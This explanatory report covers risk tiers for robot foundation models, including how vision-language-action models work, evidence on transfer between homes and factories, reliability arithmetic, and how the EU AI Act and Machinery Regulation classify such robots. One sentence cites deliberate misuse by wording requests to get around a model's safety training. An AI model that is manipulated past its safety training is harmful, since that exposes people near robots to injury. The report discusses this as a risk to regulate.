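# Risk Tiers for Robot Foundation Models Used in Homes, Factories and Defense

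## What robot foundation models and risk tiers are

A robot foundation model is a machine-learning model, trained on broad data, that can control many kinds of robot on many tasks, either as it stands or after some further training. The same model can fold shirts with a pair of arms in a house and pack boxes in a warehouse, and it could also be used in an army's supply vehicles. A risk tier is a level of legal duty, with higher tiers requiring more testing, documentation and supervision. Much of the law on AI and product safety bases the tier on a system's purpose, which is much harder to identify for a model used in machines with very different jobs than for a machine with one job. Lawmakers then have to decide whether to base duties on the job, the model or both, and which of the companies involved should carry them.

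### From one task to many

Most robots now at work don't contain a foundation model. They are single-purpose industrial machines that repeatedly do tasks such as painting cars or assembling circuit boards. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts their number at around 5 million. An engineer programs the arm's path in advance. If a car door arrives ten centimetres out of place, the arm sprays paint along the same path anyway, unless someone has fitted a sensor and written a rule for that case. This rigidity is inconvenient in production, but it makes safety easier to check because the person checking can list the machine's movements in advance.

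*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) describes five levels of robot control. At the first level, the robot follows fixed paths or simple triggers. At the second, it uses sensors to adjust a few settings. The third level consists of controllers that learn one problem on one set of hardware. Robot foundation models are the fourth level, where an engineer can adapt a broadly trained model to a new task or robot with little extra work. At the fifth, which Kube and colleagues treat as not yet reached, an instruction or a demonstration alone is enough.

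Kube and colleagues call a model a "foundation model" only if it can adapt across tasks or robot bodies. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) uses a similar definition, under which neither large size nor the ability to take instructions in plain English is enough on its own. Adaptability does not yet make a model ready for the factory. Kube and colleagues graded 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best met only a fraction of them.

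### How a vision-language-action model works

The dominant kind of robot foundation model today is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements. *Physical AI* describes a template that nearly all VLAs share. A vision encoder turns each camera image into a few hundred tokens, the small units (such as pieces of words or patches of images) that these models process. The image tokens and the instruction's tokens then go into the backbone, a large neural network that developers usually take from a vision-language model, which has already been trained on pictures and text from the web. In openly released VLAs, the backbone has 2 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A smaller network, the action module, turns the backbone's output into numbers for the motors.

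The backbone lets a person talk to the robot in ordinary language. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, tested instructions such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup", which were deliberately phrased differently from those in the robot data. Web training can link soup to spoons, but the developer needs data from robots to teach grip force and the feel of an unfamiliar arm.

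Large VLAs compute only a few times a second, while a robot needs fresh targets tens of times a second to move smoothly. Current models for handling objects therefore output a chunk, a short run of future actions (Kadam and Parsa, *Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). In π0.7 a chunk has 50 steps. Most of the robots that Ai and colleagues used run at 50 steps a second, so a chunk covers one second of motion. The robot carries out 15 or 25 steps, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and then switches to a new chunk that the model has computed from newer images. A person who steps in front of the arm can therefore affect its path only from the next chunk onwards, some tenths of a second later. This delay matters a good deal for a heavy arm at full speed, but hardly at all for a light arm folding towels.

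The way a VLA produces a chunk also has a consequence for safety testing. Many current VLAs use a method called flow matching. Write A for a chunk from a demonstration, in which a human steered the robot: a table with one row per time step and one column per motor. During training the developer fills a second table of the same shape, ε, with random noise and blends the two:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

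Here τ ranges from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The action module takes the blend and the backbone's output and produces v, an estimate of the direction A − ε from the noise to the demonstration. Training reduces the squared error ‖v − (A − ε)‖². A working robot has no demonstration, so the module starts from fresh noise and follows its own estimates for a few steps (five in π0.7) to reach a usable chunk.

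Suppose half the demonstrators reached round a glass on the left and half on the right. A model that output the average of the two routes would send the hand into the glass, whereas a model that starts from random noise can end up on either route. But the same robot can then move differently in the same scene on two occasions, so a tester learns much less from seeing it succeed once than from seeing a paint-spraying arm, which follows a fixed list of movements, succeed once. The tester needs many trials to estimate the robot's success rate.

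What happens to a chunk after that depends on the machine. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), an earlier model from the same company, sent the targets straight to simple controllers that push each joint towards its target position, with no further trajectory planning or collision detection. A product would presumably have more safeguards than this research set-up, but in a design like this, somebody who works on the robot or the site has to add any speed limit, force limit or emergency stop.

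### Training on many bodies, then on one

The robot training data rarely comes from a single robot. Black and colleagues wanted a model that would tidy homes with a wheeled, two-armed robot, and they had about 400 hours of data from such robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources: arms bolted to tables, several types of laboratory robot, and pictures and questions from the web. Since robots differ in their number of joints, the team gave every robot an action list as long as the largest one needed and filled the unused places with zeros. A second phase specialised the model for homes. The model then cleaned kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, an early sign that skills can carry over between settings.

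Training datasets have grown quickly. According to Kadam and Parsa, π0, released in 2024, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories, and the first training stage uses recordings made without a robot.

Fine-tuning, which follows broad training, is further training of the model on data for a particular robot, task or site. Kadam and Parsa describe fine-tuning on the target robot as the default, but that may change. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7, without task-specific training, performed about as well as versions of earlier models that the company had fine-tuned for single tasks, including espresso making and laundry folding. Fine-tuning is a convenient point for a regulator because someone must decide at that stage what the model will do. If a general model needs only an instruction, the person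 who types it can make that decision instead.

### The four actors

Four kinds of actor are involved in taking a robot foundation model from training to use. The model developer trains the model. The robot maker builds the robot and installs the model in it. An integrator fits the robot to a site, which may include placing fences and sensors, connecting the robot to other machinery and setting its limits. The deployer runs the robot, and in this sense a household with a robot is also a deployer.

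One firm may fill several of these roles. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes two robot makers that use fine-tuned versions of the same base model, π0.6. Weave's robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat. Ultra's robots pack online orders in its customers' warehouses, where one worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Physical Intelligence is the developer, Weave and Ultra are the robot makers, and the laundromat and warehouses are the obvious deployers. Neither case mentions a separate integrator, and Ultra says its robots fit into existing workstations within hours. Both makers also do part of the deployer's work, because their staff step in remotely when a robot gets stuck.

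Data from deployed robots can also go back into the base model, so what a robot records in one laundromat can help train a model that later controls other machines. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the broad training of its base model, missed grasps fell by 42% and human interventions by 50%.

The developer may also stay involved after the sale. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a beta service that lets customers upload data, fine-tune its models and run them on their own robots, with the computing done in the cloud. A robot maker using the service changes the model without holding a copy of it, and the robot relies on the developer's service for each new chunk. It is not obvious whether the robot maker or the developer is then responsible for how the robot behaves.

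### What a risk tier is for

A robot that moves among people can hit or cut them by accident. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) also describe deliberate misuse, such as wording a request to get around the model's safety training, and the loss of privacy when a robot carries cameras from place to place. They argue that safety needs work on the model, on the application and in the organisation that runs it, which roughly matches the division of labour among the four actors. Tests cost money and inspectors have limited time, so nobody can check every robot for everything. A tier system therefore sets the strictest requirements for the products that could do the most harm.

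To sort products this way, lawmakers need a criterion, and road vehicles offer familiar examples of the main candidates.

A use-based tier sets the level of duty by what a system is for and where it is used. A private car needs no special permit when its owner drives it to work, but in most cities it needs a taxi licence once the owner starts carrying paying passengers. Rachman and colleagues illustrate the idea for robots with a calculation. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. The same error rate could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

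A capability-based tier sets the level of duty by what a model or machine can do, or by a number that stands in for it, regardless of how it is used. In the EU, an electric bicycle counts as a bicycle if its motor has no more than 250 watts and stops helping at 25 kilometres an hour. A faster one generally counts as a moped and needs insurance, however its owner uses it. Like most proxies, wattage is easy to measure but only loosely tied to danger. For AI models, some laws use a similar proxy, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

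Under a hybrid scheme, some duties depend on capability and others on use. For example, a driver in the EU generally needs a lorry licence for a vehicle above 3.5 tonnes, whatever it carries, and a separate certificate to deliver petrol. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is a hybrid. It ties its heaviest duties for AI systems largely to use and adds others for general-purpose models.

Assigning a tier by use requires knowing how the model will be used, and a developer who licenses it to many customers may not know. A tier based on capability requires a measurement that tracks danger, which for a robot model depends a good deal on the weight and speed of the arm it controls. A hybrid scheme requires both the knowledge of use and the measurement, though different actors can supply them.

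### Model R

Model R is an invented example, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic under each scheme simple. It is a VLA with 4 billion parameters. Its developer trained the language-and-vision backbone on 10 trillion tokens, then trained the model on 1 trillion tokens of robot data from many robot bodies. The developer licenses the model to three robot makers. One builds a humanoid for homes, another builds a factory robot, and the third builds a robot that carries supplies for an army.

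These sizes are ordinary for 2026. The closest real match is π0.7, which has a backbone of 4 billion parameters and an action module of 860 million. Kadam and Parsa put most recent VLAs between 3 and 7 billion parameters, but some are far larger. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes one with 552 billion, 138 times the size of Model R, although robot training adjusts only its action module.

A rough calculation also supports the figure of a trillion robot tokens. *H-VLA* (2026) puts the proprietary part of π0's training data at 903 million time steps. If a robot has three cameras and each picture becomes a few hundred tokens, one time step is roughly 1,000 tokens, so 903 million steps are about 0.9 trillion tokens. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but the order of magnitude is right.

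The supply chain differs for each robot. The maker of the humanoid probably ships it straight to a household, without an integrator. A factory would normally hire an integrator or use its own engineers. The army runs its own robots, perhaps with a contractor to fit them out. If all three robots were told to carry a box across the room, they would, before any fine-tuning, use identical parameters to turn camera images into motion. But the house may have a toddler on the floor, the factory has trained workers and a stop button within reach, and the box in the army depot may hold ammunition.

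## Finding out how far one model carries between settings

A shared model is a problem for use-based tiers only if it can work in a house, a factory and an army depot. If every new site effectively needed a new model, lawmakers could classify each robot by its job and ignore where its software came from.

"One model" can mean several things, though. The developer may ship identical weights (the trained parameters) to every customer, for homes and factories alike. Each robot maker may instead fine-tune the base model into its own version. Or a general language model, such as people use for text and code, may send commands to a separate controller that moves the robot. How far a test result carries over depends on the arrangement. A fault in the weights is present in every robot that uses those weights. Fine-tuning may remove that fault or add another. Two robots that share a language model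 can still have unrelated controllers for their movements.

The public evidence comes from homes, laboratories, a laundromat, warehouses and car plants. None of the tests below took place in a military setting.

### Identical weights

One way to test whether a model carries between settings is to run a robot with the same weights in a building that was not in its training data. Physical Intelligence did this with π0.5, its home-tidying model. *Physical Intelligence's Vision-Language-Action Model, π₀.₅, Delivers a More Generalized Robot Brain* quotes the company as saying that the model "can perform a variety of tasks in entirely new homes". Black and colleagues also varied the number of places in the training data. With about 100 places, the model did about as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes. This is encouraging for household robots, because makers can't collect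 data in every buyer's home.

But the tests in real homes covered only three homes. If a model works in a share p of all homes and testers pick three at random, it works in all three with probability p³, which is 5% when p is 0.37. So even three successes out of three would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a model that fails in six homes out of ten. Repeating each task many times doesn't help much, because testers mostly learn more about the same three homes.

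Other experiments change the robot's body. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released a VLA called Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. According to the technology site gmagazine, a single checkpoint (one saved set of weights) drives the humanoid Apollo 2 with two different kinds of hand, and also the Franka Duo, which has two-fingered grippers. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists these success rates from the company's own charts:

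| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Picking up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Picking up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Picking up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | Ziplock bag task | 40% |
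| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | Dustpan task | 32% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The weights clearly do something useful on all three set-ups, but their success rate depends heavily on the task, even when the body stays the same. The same hand removed a bulb in 92% of attempts but inserted one in only 36%. A regulator who asked for a single success rate for this model could get almost any answer between a third and nine tenths, depending on the tasks tested.

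The success rates for the SharpaWave hands are all multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 trials per task, although DeepMind may have run more. With 25 trials, 23 successes are consistent with a true rate from about 74% to 99%, and 8 successes with one from about 15% to 54%. So the gap between the best and worst tasks is real, but the order of the dustpan and rubbish bag tasks could easily reverse in a second round of testing.

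On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind followed this model with *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, which it presents as "capable of intelligently controlling any type of robot". 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that the company's team evaluated the new model on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquid. On some tasks, the success rate rose by as much as 100% over earlier models. If that is a relative increase, a task that used to succeed 32% of the time would still fail 36% of the time.

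### A tuned version for each job

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a smaller version of the model that runs on the robot itself and can be fine-tuned for a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. DeepMind says this works even when the new robot has a drastically different shape, different sensors and a different number of joints. The announcement shows three such robots at work but gives no success rates. If each example lasts a minute, 200 take about three hours and twenty minutes to record, which a small firm could do in an afternoon.

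Difficult tasks seem to need a similar amount of data. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its latest model to solve a set of manipulation challenges that an outsider had designed to be too hard for robots, including inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. Someone steered the robot through a task hundreds of times, and the company then trained a model on the recordings. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer admits he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to need force sensors, which the company's robots don't have.

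Making hundreds of recordings takes real effort, but little compared with collecting the 10,000 hours or more of data behind the base model. A customer with Model R could plausibly adapt it within a week to a job its developer never considered.

The most prominent factory result so far is also a case of fine-tuning. Google DeepMind, Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik put Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked loose metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. A separate reasoning model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports a 96% success rate and describes the project as a proof of concept.

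宋 reports that, according to Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, performance improved markedly after a few weeks of post-training (more training after the broad phase), then dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line. Apptronik also says that its robots collect training data at customers such as Mercedes-Benz and the logistics company GXO, and that this data goes into the Gemini Robotics models. The model may therefore have been trained on data showing Mercedes parts, or even Mercedes plants, before the test. The trial supports the narrower finding that a skill learned in preparation can carry over to a working line, not that a general model can cope with an unfamiliar factory. That finding is still useful, because many laboratory demonstrations never get that far.

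The 96% is also hard to interpret because the companies haven't disclosed the number of trials, how long the test ran or how fast the line moved. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 95% to 97%. The meaning of the figure also depends on what counts as one success. If a container holds ten brackets and errors are independent, a 96% rate per bracket means that about 66% of containers (0.96¹⁰) have no errors. If 96% is instead the rate per container, the robot handles each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time.

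In live commercial work, Weave's laundry robot ran autonomously 92% of the time, and Ultra's robots packed 165 items an hour, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). At that rate, the laundry robot needs a person for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day. The autonomy rate also doesn't measure how well a robot does its work. A robot that folds a shirt badly without help still counts as autonomous, while one that stops for help before crushing a parcel gets a lower score, even though it may well be safer.

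There is little other commercial evidence. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, describes deployment data for general-model robots as thin and places most such systems at the research, pilot or early-commercial stage. China installed 295,045 industrial robots in 2024, but the official count doesn't separate robots that run a reusable model from those that follow a fixed program.

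Models may also come to need less tuning. Ai and colleagues got their results with an untuned π0.7. If other developers can repeat those results outside the laboratory, more robots will run on identical weights, and tests of those weights will be relevant to more settings.

### A language model directing a controller

General language models learn mostly from text, code and images, and their developers don't build them to move robot arms. They can still run a robot if something else handles the movement. In tests by the AI company Anthropic, success depended heavily on how the model was connected to the robot. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or used simple orientation tools. Anthropic also found that frontier models at the time could not control a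 humanoid without a pretrained controller, though newer models had made real gains.

Speed is another limit. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, attributes the long delay between commands to the models' slow reasoning and the internet connection. It also warns that this kind of control may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most in safety-critical work, though its author expects both problems to be surmountable. A language model that needs three seconds to answer can decide which shelf a box should go on, but the controller has to catch the box when it slips.

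DeepMind's robots divide the work in a similar way. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a vision-language model, talks to people, plans tasks that last several minutes and hands the individual actions to the VLA. Parada says it can also detect people nearby, call a safety tool and stop the robot if someone comes too close. Some of the safety behaviour may therefore come from the general model, but whether the robot stops in time still depends on its brakes, its speed and what its cameras can see from where they are mounted.

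This arrangement gives one model the widest reach. Anyone with an account can connect the language model to a robot that accepts commands over a network, without fine-tuning the model or signing a contract with its developer. The developer may not know that the model is directing a robot.

### What is missing for industry

All these experiments measure whether a robot finishes a task, but factories require much more. Kube and colleagues reviewed the literature on industrial deployment, grouped the requirements they found under eleven headings, and divided those into 149 criteria. Some criteria concern the model, and others concern the tools and support around it. Grading the models took 48,276 separate judgements. A language model helped make them under deliberately strict rules, and the team validated the results against expert opinion.

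The leading models tended to do well under one or two headings and poorly under the rest. For example, a model might adapt well to new tasks but do poorly on response time or working beside people. Kube and colleagues conclude that industrial progress depends less on isolated benchmark results than on combining safety, real-time operation, robust perception, interaction with people and affordable integration in an auditable system. They say an adaptable model also needs to follow instructions dependably and operate safely under uncertainty to become a true generalist.

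The survey may understate what companies have built privately, because a strict grader working from published descriptions will probably mark a feature as absent when nobody has written about it. Kube and colleagues also warn that snapshots of this field quickly go out of date. Still, the gaps the survey found match the missing details of the Mercedes trial rather well. The trial's 96 per cent is a benchmark-style result, but the companies did not disclose the pace of the line or the length of the run, which a plant would need to know to plan around the robot.

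### Reliability over a working day

A success rate that looks good in a demonstration can look quite different after a day's work. For N movements with a success rate p, the expected number of errors is

E = N(1 − p)

The 100 mistakes a day in Rachman and colleagues' example come from this calculation with N = 10,000 and p = 0.99. Ten thousand movements in an eight-hour shift is about one every three seconds, which is fast but plausible for a factory arm. The same robot would make 400 mistakes a day at a 96% success rate, and would need 99.99% to make only one.

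The sum doesn't assume that errors are independent. A hundred errors may be spread evenly through the day, or ninety of them may come in one hour when low sun shines into the camera. The average is the same, but the second pattern is much worse for whoever has to step in.

Most errors probably aren't serious. If a robot misses 1% of its grasps and each attempt is independent, allowing one retry raises its success rate from 99% to 99.99% and takes only a few seconds. But retrying only helps with errors that leave the scene intact, so it doesn't help once the robot has knocked a glass off the table. Task success rates don't show this difference, because a bracket that lands softly in the wrong container and a bracket that hits a worker each count as one failure.

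Suppose Model R makes 99% of movements without error in both the factory robot and the home humanoid. The factory robot makes 10,000 movements a day, so it makes 100 errors. The humanoid makes, say, 500 movements a day and 5 errors. If the maker has sold 1,000 humanoids, each to a different home, together they make 5,000 errors a day. If one error in 1,000 ends with the robot touching someone who didn't expect it, that happens about once every ten days in the factory and five times a day across the homes.

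The weak point in this calculation is the one-in-1,000 figure. It depends on the model's weights, but also on how close people stand, whether there is a fence and whether there are toddlers in the building. It is very unlikely to be the same in a factory as in a home, and testing the model alone can't determine it.

Testing for rare errors also takes many trials. If a robot's failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below f, a tester needs enough trials without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/f trials. For a failure rate of 1%, that is about 300 trials. For one in 10,000, it is about 30,000, or three full days of work for the factory robot. For a dangerous failure that should happen less than once in a million movements, it is about 3 million, or 300 days.

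The humanoid would need 60 days to make 30,000 movements in one home, and the results would mainly show how it performs in that home. Spreading the trials over many homes is much more informative, but the maker has to choose homes that resemble those of future customers, including homes with steep stairs and large dogs. The maker can't shorten the testing by counting the factory's 30,000 movements, because the formula only holds if the trials come from the conditions the robot will face.

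### What transfers and what each site has to establish

Skills transfer between settings, though unevenly. Experiments support the transfer of grasping, placing and tidying across rooms for π0.5 and across robot bodies for Gemini Robotics 2. Perception appears to transfer too, since a model that cleans an unfamiliar kitchen has to recognise plates and drawers that were not in its training data. Planning transfers furthest, because a general language model with no robot-specific training can direct a robot through several steps if a competent controller handles the movement. Even when a new job needs fine-tuning, a few hundred examples can be enough because the base model already has most of what the job requires. This is enough transfer to make Model R a realistic case for homes and factories.

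Success rates do not transfer in the same way, so they have to be measured in trials with the objects, lighting and layout of the place where the robot will work, and with the robot's own hands. Each site also needs measurements of the arm's weight and speed, the force on contact and the robot's stopping distance to establish what a failed movement does there. Success rates can't show whether hazards carry over between sites as skills do.

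Engineers would record the results as an operating domain, meaning the places, tasks, speeds, loads and nearby people for which tests have shown the robot to be safe. For the factory version of Model R, this might be one cell, brackets of up to two kilograms, a set maximum speed and trained adults outside a marked line. The model would still run with a heavier part or a visitor inside the line, but the tests would not cover those conditions.

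The domain also includes the people available to help the robot. The laundry robot's 92% depends on someone handling the other 8%. A warehouse can arrange this with a remote operator and a good connection, but a household may have neither if a robot carrying a basket stops on the stairs late at night.

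## Classifying the model by use under existing law

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use, so the same weights can be high-risk in one robot and nearly free of duties in another. A company that sells a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document the system, keep logs, allow for human oversight and test its accuracy. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machines, toys and medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring.

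Model R's factory robot and home humanoid must both go through these tests. The army's supply robot does not, because the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The developer may have separate duties if Model R counts as a general-purpose AI model, but those don't depend on what the robots do.

### What the maker says the robot is for

Classification starts with the intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents. The provider of a finished robot is normally the robot maker, because it sells the machine under its own name. If the maker advertises the robot in its brochure for laundry, dishes and tidying, regulators therefore classify it as a housework robot, even if the same model could also learn to handle surgical tools.

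General-purpose robots are harder to classify by use because providers may market them for almost anything. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude a use if the provider's examples and marketing promote it.

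Suppose the developer of Model R sells a complete cloud-based control system under the slogan "any robot, any task". Its launch video shows a robot timing warehouse workers, but page 40 of its terms prohibits monitoring workers. Under the draft's approach, the system is high-risk despite that prohibition. The developer would have a much better case for avoiding that classification if all its material described packing boxes and repeated the prohibition.

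This approach matters less for Article 6(1), because a broad sales pitch can add uses but can't change which products need outside testing. It is also open to challenge, because the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose. The draft guidelines repeat this distinction but then treat foreseeability as a reason to widen the intended purpose. A provider could reply that a use it clearly forbids is misuse, even if it is foreseeable. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

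The Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by early December 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, it extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised to adopt them by the end of the year. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists no adoption among the developments up to 24 November. The draft also predates the July 2026 amendments to the Act, so parts of its guidance on machinery are already out of date.

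### When the model is a safety component

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk only if it meets two conditions. It must be a regulated product or a safety component of one. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks that it meets the legal requirements.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property, but the text now defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or property. Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of functions such as automation, convenience and quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety (Article 6(1b)).

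Lawmakers wanted the change to narrow the class, and it probably does for smart thermostats, but it makes much less difference for robot arms. If a bad output from Model R can swing a two-kilogram bracket into someone's head, Article 6(1b) applies, even if the factory robot's maker says the model only automates the handling of brackets.

The European Commission's draft gives examples of what counts as a safety component. A vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a stop has a safety function. Software that makes a gas boiler more efficient has no such function, but it is still a safety component if the boiler's design lets a software fault cause a carbon monoxide leak. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a higher bill.

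The boiler example suggests that the equipment around the model matters too. Suppose the factory arm works behind a fence, and a separate controller cuts its power when someone opens the gate. If Model R produces a wild movement, the arm may hit the fence, but it can't reach anyone. The maker could argue that a failure of the model alone endangers nobody, and support this with an analysis of how each part can fail. The argument is weaker for property, which the definition also covers, because the fence doesn't protect the car body in front of the arm.

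The home humanoid works around people without a fence. It can fall on a toddler or drop a pan of boiling water, and cutting its power may make it fall, so Model R is almost certainly a safety component in this robot.

The texts differ on how likely the danger must be. The definition covers a component whose failure "endangers" people, while Article 6(1b) covers a system whose failure "would endanger" health and safety. The Commission's draft covers a system whose failure "could endanger" them, provided the possibility is more than theoretical. For a robot that hurts someone once in ten million movements, the choice of wording may determine how it is classified. The final guidelines would be a good place to resolve this.

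### Which machines need outside assessment

Most robots don't meet the other condition, which is that the product must require a third-party assessment. Under the AI Act, product law determines which products need one, and for factory robots that law is the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive.

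The Regulation has three routes to market. For the categories in Part A of its Annex I, the maker must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The body can examine a sample machine, audit the maker's whole quality system or check a single unit. For the categories in Part B, the maker may assess its own product if the product follows harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements. These are official technical standards, and a product that follows them counts as meeting the law. Makers of all other machines can assess their own products.

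The Commission's draft treats Parts A and B alike under the AI Act. A maker that self-assesses under Part B avoids the notified body's fee, but an AI safety component in its machine is still high-risk. The July amendments confirm that the maker can still self-assess when the component is high-risk.

Neither part lists industrial robots as such. The European Parliament summarises Part A as six categories, four of which cover older mechanical hazards such as vehicle servicing lifts and cartridge-operated tools. The other two cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour that rely on machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machinery with such systems built in.

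The Part A test requires the learned system to ensure a safety function. This is narrower than the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which also covers a system whose failure would be dangerous. In the factory robot described above, Model R steers the arm, but a separate controller keeps people safe. The machine therefore stays out of Part A, its maker can assess it without a third party, and Model R isn't high-risk in that robot, even if one of its mistakes could break someone's arm. By contrast, a small network that only watches for people and stops the machine could bring the robot into Part A.

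Even then, the notified bodies' joint guidance, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), limits the assessment to the embedded system rather than the whole robot. An assessor could therefore approve the network that spots people without assessing the model that moves the arm. In practice, the assessor will presumably ask about the arm as well, because it seems very hard to judge a stop function without knowing how far the arm travels before it stops.

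The Commission can amend both parts of the list, but only slowly. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *MEG meeting minutes* (2025), member states had to submit accident data by 20 July 2025 and must do so every five years. The Commission then has a year to analyse the data and propose changes. The 2025 data can't contain much about robots that run foundation models, because hardly any were in commercial use. The next data is due in July 2030, so proposals based on it would come in 2031.

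### Whether a network that no longer learns is "self-evolving"

Suppose the maker does use a neural network to detect people and stop the arm. The network was trained on millions of images before the sale, and its weights have not changed since. If it counts as "self-evolving", the network is high-risk and a notified body must assess the robot; otherwise, the maker can assess the robot without one. Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and that most machine-learning systems in use are likewise fixed after training.

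The wording favours leaving out networks with fixed weights, because they don't evolve, by themselves or otherwise. The Regulation's safety requirements also require makers to consider hazards that may arise during a machine's life from the intended evolution of its behaviour, which only makes sense for behaviour that changes after the sale. The drafting history supports the same reading. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI systems that ensure safety functions in general, and Parliament and the member states replaced this with the phrase about self-evolving behaviour. When lawmakers wanted to include both fixed and evolving systems, in the AI Act, they defined an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

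The purpose of the rule, however, suggests that it also covers networks with fixed weights. Few makers would let an emergency stop retrain itself on a factory floor, so a category limited to systems that do so would be nearly empty. The Regulation's preamble justifies outside assessment partly by these systems' opacity and dependence on data, and a network with fixed weights is just as opaque. The word "partially" also gives a regulator some room to adopt the broader reading.

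On balance, the text supports the narrow reading that a network that stopped learning before the sale is not self-evolving and doesn't need a notified body under Part A. But the argument from purpose is strong enough that a maker who relies on this reading takes a real risk. The Commission's official guide to the Regulation should help, though it won't be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the official guide's first four chapters were approved on 5 November 2026, but that the group writing the draft on AI safety functions had not yet fully approved it.

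In the meantime, the maker can avoid the question by using a conventional laser scanner and safety controller, neither of which uses machine learning. If the maker buys a separate person-detecting device from a supplier, that device may fall under Part B, which lists person-detecting protective devices whether or not they use machine learning. A system that adjusts its own weights on site belongs in Part A on either reading.

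### What high-risk status means for machinery since July 2026

Under the original AI Act, the maker of a high-risk machine would have had to meet both the Act's requirements and those of the Machinery Regulation. Annex I lists the product laws in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A, but mainly through the product law for those under Section B, such as cars and aircraft.

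In July 2026, the European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For a high-risk system in a machine, the only provisions that now apply directly are Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly cover amendments to other laws, transitional rules and reviews. The Act's provisions on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials, can apply later. A neural network that stops a robot arm may still be classed as high-risk, but the Act's rules on training data, logs and human oversight no longer bind its maker directly.

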